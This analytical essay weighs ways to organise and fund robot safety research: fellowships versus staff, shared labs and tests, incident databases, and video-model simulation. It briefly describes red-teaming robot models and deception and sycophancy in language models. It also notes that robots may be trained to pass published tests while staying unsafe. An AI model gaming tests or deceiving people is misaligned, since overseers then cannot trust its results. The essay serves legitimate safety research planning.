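Staff at Convergent Robotics, the lab that Alt and colleagues are launching, would try to make leading robot models misbehave on real robots, in scenarios based on specific threats, and then develop fixes. Alt and colleagues plan to work directly with standards bodies and the companies that build the models. They name no funder. Working closely with companies could get fixes adopted early, but a company could end the arrangement after an embarrassing result. The lab would be more independent if its contracts guaranteed access for a fixed period and the right to publish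 findings about serious hazards.

The University of York already has a centre of this kind, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which studies how to justify confidence in robots and other autonomous systems before and after they go into use. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, or a little over £1 million a year. The centre publishes free guidance and has contributed to a draft British framework for validating AI in healthcare. It also hosts a doctoral programme, with 12 places planned for the first year, according to University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy*.

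The university calls the centre neutral and independent, although industry backs some of its work. For example, DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* describes a joint project that will support two doctoral students. Test facilities cost more than supporting students. York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, which contains robotics laboratories, cost £45 million, according to BLM Forum, more than three times the Foundation's grant.

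A government can also pay for research without employing the researchers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did this with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that contain machine learning, including robots, medical software and financial software. The programme had two philanthropic partners, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $5 million grant towards it. The partners could read proposals and anonymous reviews, but only NSF could choose the winners. A similar arrangement would let robot makers pay for safety research without choosing who does it.

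NSF had to define safety research to fund it. It excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures. A stronger gripper that dropped fewer knives would probably not have qualified, but a method for detecting that a knife was about to slip could have. The rule still allowed projects aimed directly at safety that also made a robot more capable. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which would have ruled out much of the work on tricking robots.

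Applicants had to state in plain English what they meant by safety and under what conditions their system would be safe. Proposals for more than $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual learning system, or NSF would return them without review. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. The call's last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived it.

A public institute employs its own researchers. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies injury and illness at work, set up a Center for Occupational Robotics Research in 2017. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off close to 900 of NIOSH's 1,000 employees. The administration had rescinded all the layoffs by January 2026, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of laid-off researchers at US workplace safety center are being reinstated*. Staff in the Division of Safety Research,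 which appears to house the robotics centre, had already learned they would return, according to ASSP's *Department of Health and Human Services Reinstates Some NIOSH Positions*.

Congress gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 financial year (UCSF, *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*, 2026), but replacing experienced staff takes time. The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back* (2026) reports that many researchers left a laboratory in Spokane during the layoff. It is unclear how many of the robotics centre's staff remain.

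National AI safety institutes are another possible public host, as Perlo and colleagues suggest. They have experience testing general-purpose models, but they would still need robots and people who know how to run them.

The last model is a safety unit inside a company, such as Google DeepMind's. The tables compare all six:

| Model and host | Who pays | Main disciplines | Access to robots |
|---|---|---|---|
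| Physical AI Safety Institute (non-profit) | Seed grant and donations | Robotics, machine learning | Lends robots to fellows |
| Convergent Robotics (independent lab) | No funder named | Robotics, AI safety, experts on particular threats | Tests on real robots |
| York centre (university) | Charity, donors, industry | Safety engineering, computer science, governance | On-site test facilities |
| NSF programme (government funder) | Government and philanthropy | Machine learning, mathematical verification | Larger projects must test a real system |
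| NIOSH centre (public institute) | Government | Occupational health, engineering | Laboratories and workplaces |
| Company unit | The company | Robotics, machine learning | The company's own robots |

| Model | Power over releases | Publication | How it judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI Safety Institute | None | Public workshop reports, free course | New researchers and shared tools |
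| Convergent Robotics | None, unless a company grants it | Selective | No measure stated; wants companies to adopt its fixes |
| York centre | None, but contributes to standards | Free guidance | No measure stated; points to use of its guidance |
| NSF programme | None | Public summary of each project | Developers can show why a system is safe |
| NIOSH centre | None; makes recommendations | Public research | Fewer injuries and illnesses at work |
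| Company unit | Whatever the company grants | Company decides | Company decides |

None of the five outside organisations can stop a release. A regulator could, as California's did with Waymo on freeways, so outside researchers need a way to get their findings to regulators. Only NIOSH aims to reduce injuries directly. The others count things that might lead to fewer injuries, such as trained researchers. This is reasonable while there are too few household robots to measure injury rates, but an organisation could do well on these measures without making anyone safer.

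### Thirty fellows or five researchers

Häon and Stocking argue that a fellowship training thirty researchers a year would achieve much more than a team of five. The five might write excellent papers, but they would probably have done strong work elsewhere. The same could be true of the fellows, since people who win competitive fellowships may be the ones most likely to enter the field without them.

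Suppose that a share *s* of the fellows work on robot safety afterwards, that a share *e* would have done so anyway, and that each stays for *L* years on average. A year's fellows then add 30(s − e)L years of research. Five employees add five years of research for each year of funding, if none of them would otherwise have worked on robot safety. The fellowship adds more when:

30(s − e)L > 5

If people stay for one year, the fellowship has to bring in more than five researchers who would not have come anyway. If they stay for three years, two are enough. Either requirement is easy to meet, so the Institute's claim is plausible.

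The two options might also cost about the same. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Over 12 weeks, that is about $36,000 per fellow, or $1.1 million for thirty, not counting housing, staff and robots. Five researchers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year.

The value of *s* could be high, since MATS reports that about 80% of its former fellows work directly in AI safety or security. But nobody has measured *e* well. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 AI safety training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found none that had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. In a MATS survey that 46% of former fellows answered, 30% of respondents said they would have participated without a stipend. Such motivated people might well have become safety researchers anyway.

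Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if they would have arrived eventually. The formula can include this benefit by counting the time saved. A fellowship that brings someone into the field six months early adds half a year of research.

Thomas-Walters also argues that a fellow who gets a job adds to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. In a later survey by MATS (2026), 32 former fellows credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, and 30 with strengthening their CVs. Unlike better skills, a stronger CV may help one applicant beat another without adding to what the field can do.

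The next table includes this effect. Every figure is an assumption, except that the 80% of fellows who stay in the first case comes from MATS. Each person who stays does so for three years:

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who work on robot safety afterwards | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| Fellows who would have done so anyway | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Extra people | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Share in jobs nobody as good would have filled | 100% | 50% | 25% |
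| Researchers added to the field | 18 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Years of research added | 54 | 9 | 2.25 |

The fellowship produces far more research than the team's five years in the optimistic case, clearly more in the middle case, and less in the pessimistic case. The table excludes work done during the 12-week fellowship, which would total about seven years across thirty fellows, though much of that time would go into learning. If that time were worth a quarter as much as the employees' time, it would add about 1.7 years and would not change which option produces more research in any of the three cases.

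The comparison also leaves out the fellows' later salaries, because other organisations pay them. In the middle case, nine years of research at $200,000 a year would cost $1.8 million. With the fellowship, the total is $2.9 million, or about $320,000 for each year of research, compared with $200,000 for the team. A fellowship is therefore a good investment if companies and universities will pay for safety researchers once they are trained, or if there are no qualified people to hire. If there are too few jobs instead, a funder would do better to pay salaries.

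Robot safety may well be short of both people and jobs. Häon and Stocking know of no fellowship like MATS for physical AI, which suggests that few fellows would enter the field on their own. But the field has so little dedicated funding that the people the Institute trains may find few jobs.

Mentors could also be scarce. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At the same ratio, 30 fellows would need 25 mentors, and few people know the subject well enough to mentor. The Institute might get more from its fellowship by also hiring a few permanent researchers, who could mentor some of the fellows, maintain the robots and continue projects that take longer than 12 weeks.

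The Institute could find out whether its fellowship works by following the applicants it almost accepted, as Thomas-Walters recommends for existing programmes. It would compare how many of them were working on robot safety 18 months later with how many of the applicants it only just accepted were. One year's applicants would be too few, because with 15 people in each group, a difference of 18 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The Institute would have to combine several years or pool its results with other programmes. It should also decide what counts as success before anyone looks at the data.

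### Robots and shared tests

A shared laboratory could save a lot of money, because robot safety research needs much more equipment than chatbot research, which can often start with an ordinary graphics card and paid access to a model. The laboratory would need several kinds of robot, since a method that works for a fixed arm may not work for a humanoid.

Researchers also need shared tests. If one group counts every hard contact as a violation and another counts only injuries, nobody can tell whose robot is safer. The Institute's competitions could help, since it plans to publish each task with a scoring method and a baseline result.

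Developers can train a robot to pass a published test. A robot might learn to keep knives away from the mannequin in the test and still hand one to a child. The organisers therefore need to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. An independent lab would be well placed to do this, because a company would have to carefully separate the staff who write the tests from those who train its robots.

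### Collecting incident reports

Household robots have no records comparable to the crash data that made it possible to judge Waymo's safety, and even workplace records are sparse. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching official records for keywords. That is too few to compare robot designs, and the count excludes nonfatal injuries.

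A useful incident report would record what someone asked the robot to do, what its sensors detected, which version of the policy was running and what happened next. Companies would also have to report how many hours their robots operated, because ten injuries in a million hours would be much better than ten in a thousand.

Near misses matter because injuries are rare. Suppose that 10,000 household robots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, and an update doubles the risk. Injuries would rise from slightly less than one a month to slightly less than two, and it could take a year or more to be confident that anything had changed. If there were 100 near misses for every injury, near misses would rise from about 83 a month to 167, an increase analysts could notice within weeks. Counting near misses works only if they have the same causes as injuries, so analysts would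 have to keep checking that they do.

Companies have reasons to keep such reports private, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. The United States reduced a similar problem in aviation by having NASA, which does not license pilots, collect confidential reports of errors and near misses. NIOSH could do the same for workplace robots, if its robotics centre still has the staff. Injuries at home fall outside its remit, so another body, such as a consumer safety agency, would need to collect those reports.

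Household reports would also raise privacy problems, because the most useful evidence is often a recording from inside someone's home. The host could ask owners for permission, store a short clip instead of a full day's recording, and give outside researchers a written description when that would be enough.

### Deciding which events count as harm

Somebody has to decide what belongs in such a database. Suppose a care robot tidies away a resident's walking frame, and she stays in her chair all afternoon because she can't reach it. She isn't injured, and the robot completed its task. An engineer might not record anything, while a care worker would probably call it a serious failure.

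The organisations in the tables have too few people to make such judgments. Häon and Stocking suggest five subjects for their first fellows: interpreting robot models, attacking them, monitoring them while they run, transferring safe behaviour from simulators to real robots, and protecting fleets from hackers. None of these is about what counts as harm. York is better placed, since its research priorities include human-centred autonomy and governance. NSF required applicants to define safety, but engineers could do so without consulting the people their system might hurt.

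One remedy would be a panel that included doctors, care workers, lawyers, ethicists and people who live with robots. Its members could judge the same cases separately before discussing them, which would reveal where they disagreed. Researchers could then train and test robots on the cases the panel broadly agreed on, and pass the rest to a regulator or an elected body.

### Testing robots in generated video

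Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a way to test robot policies using a model based on Veo, which generates video, instead of slow or dangerous physical tests. The researchers start with images of a real scene and can edit them to add an unfamiliar object or change the background. The robot's policy chooses an action based on these images, and the video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show afterwards. The policy then responds to the predicted images, and the cycle repeats without any real robot moving.

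The researchers checked the method against more than 1,600 trials with a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better and which changes to a scene would reduce performance the most. The researchers also used it to search for unsafe behaviour, such as actions made dangerous by an object they had added to the scene.

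Ranking policies is easier than measuring how safe they are. Suppose one policy injures someone in 1 of 1,000 runs and another in 1 of 10,000. A simulator that makes both look ten times safer will still rank them correctly, but a company relying on its figures would greatly underestimate the danger. Video models may also be least reliable where safety depends on details that are hard to see, such as how firmly a robot is gripping someone's wrist or whether a pan is hot.

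Simulation is better suited to finding dangerous cases for people to check than to showing that a robot is safe. Suppose 1 in 1,000 runs is unsafe, and a simulated test flags 90% of the unsafe runs and 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 unsafe runs and 4,995 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged runs would be unsafe, but researchers would have about 5,000 runs to examine instead of 100,000. The test would also miss ten unsafe runs, so researchers couldn't use it alone to declare the robot safe.

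A company that owns both the robot policy and the video model can run such tests whenever it likes. An independent lab would need permission to use those models, or would have to build its own simulator and repeat the comparison with real robots.

### How much of the research AI could do

AI systems could do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

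Robot safety has problems of this kind. A simulator can measure whether a robot presses too hard or tilts a full cup, so an AI agent could try many training methods and keep the best. The walking frame would be harder, because somebody first has to recognise the problem and find a way to measure it.

Physical trials would also limit the pace of research. Suppose testing a method takes 1,000 trials of two minutes each, or about 33 hours. If AI agents proposed 100 methods, one robot working around the clock would need about 139 days to test them. Faster AI research would therefore increase the demand for robots, for people to reset and repair them, and for simulators good enough to rule out the weaker methods.

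AI is less impressive at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would typically score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little skill. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, published in November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The low scores could be partly bad luck, but they don't suggest that newer models judge proposals better.

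These results affect the case for the fellowship because a 12-week project on a problem defined by a mentor is close to the kind of work that AI agents already do well. If AI takes over more of this work, the field will need fewer people to carry out well-defined experiments and more who can choose problems, work with physical robots and judge harm. The fellowship could still be a good way to learn those skills, but the Institute might have to give fellows more practice in choosing their own problems.

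### Which model suits which view

The university centre should be most useful to people who think preventing harm is partly a philosophical problem. It can bring ethicists and engineers together for years, and it has no product to launch. A university has no authority to decide how much risk a family or worker must accept, but it can clarify the options for the legislature or regulator that decides.

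Those who want a dedicated field would do best to combine the Institute's fellowship with a funding programme like NSF's. The fellowship could train researchers, who could then stay in the field on grants. A programme of NSF's size, $10 million a year, could support about 50 researchers at $200,000 each if it spent nothing on equipment or overheads. That would remove much of the doubt about whether trained fellows could find jobs. A new programme would probably need to drop NSF's ban on research into attacks, since a hacked robot can injure someone as easily as a badly trained one.

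If safety research belongs inside capability work, the best place for it is a unit within the robot company. Its staff can influence training data and hardware early, and study failures that outsiders never hear about. An independent lab would complement the unit by testing the finished robot, provided the company agreed in advance to give it access and respond to its findings.

If product standards and law are enough, the most useful models are a public institute and a centre like York's, which can turn research into guidance and standards. Accident insurers paid for the experiments behind the force limits for robot arms, and a public institute could pay for the tests that regulators need for learned policies. Its funding would need to be secure for longer than one government's term, because a standards committee can't rely on measurements from a laboratory that may lose most of its staff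 before the work is finished.
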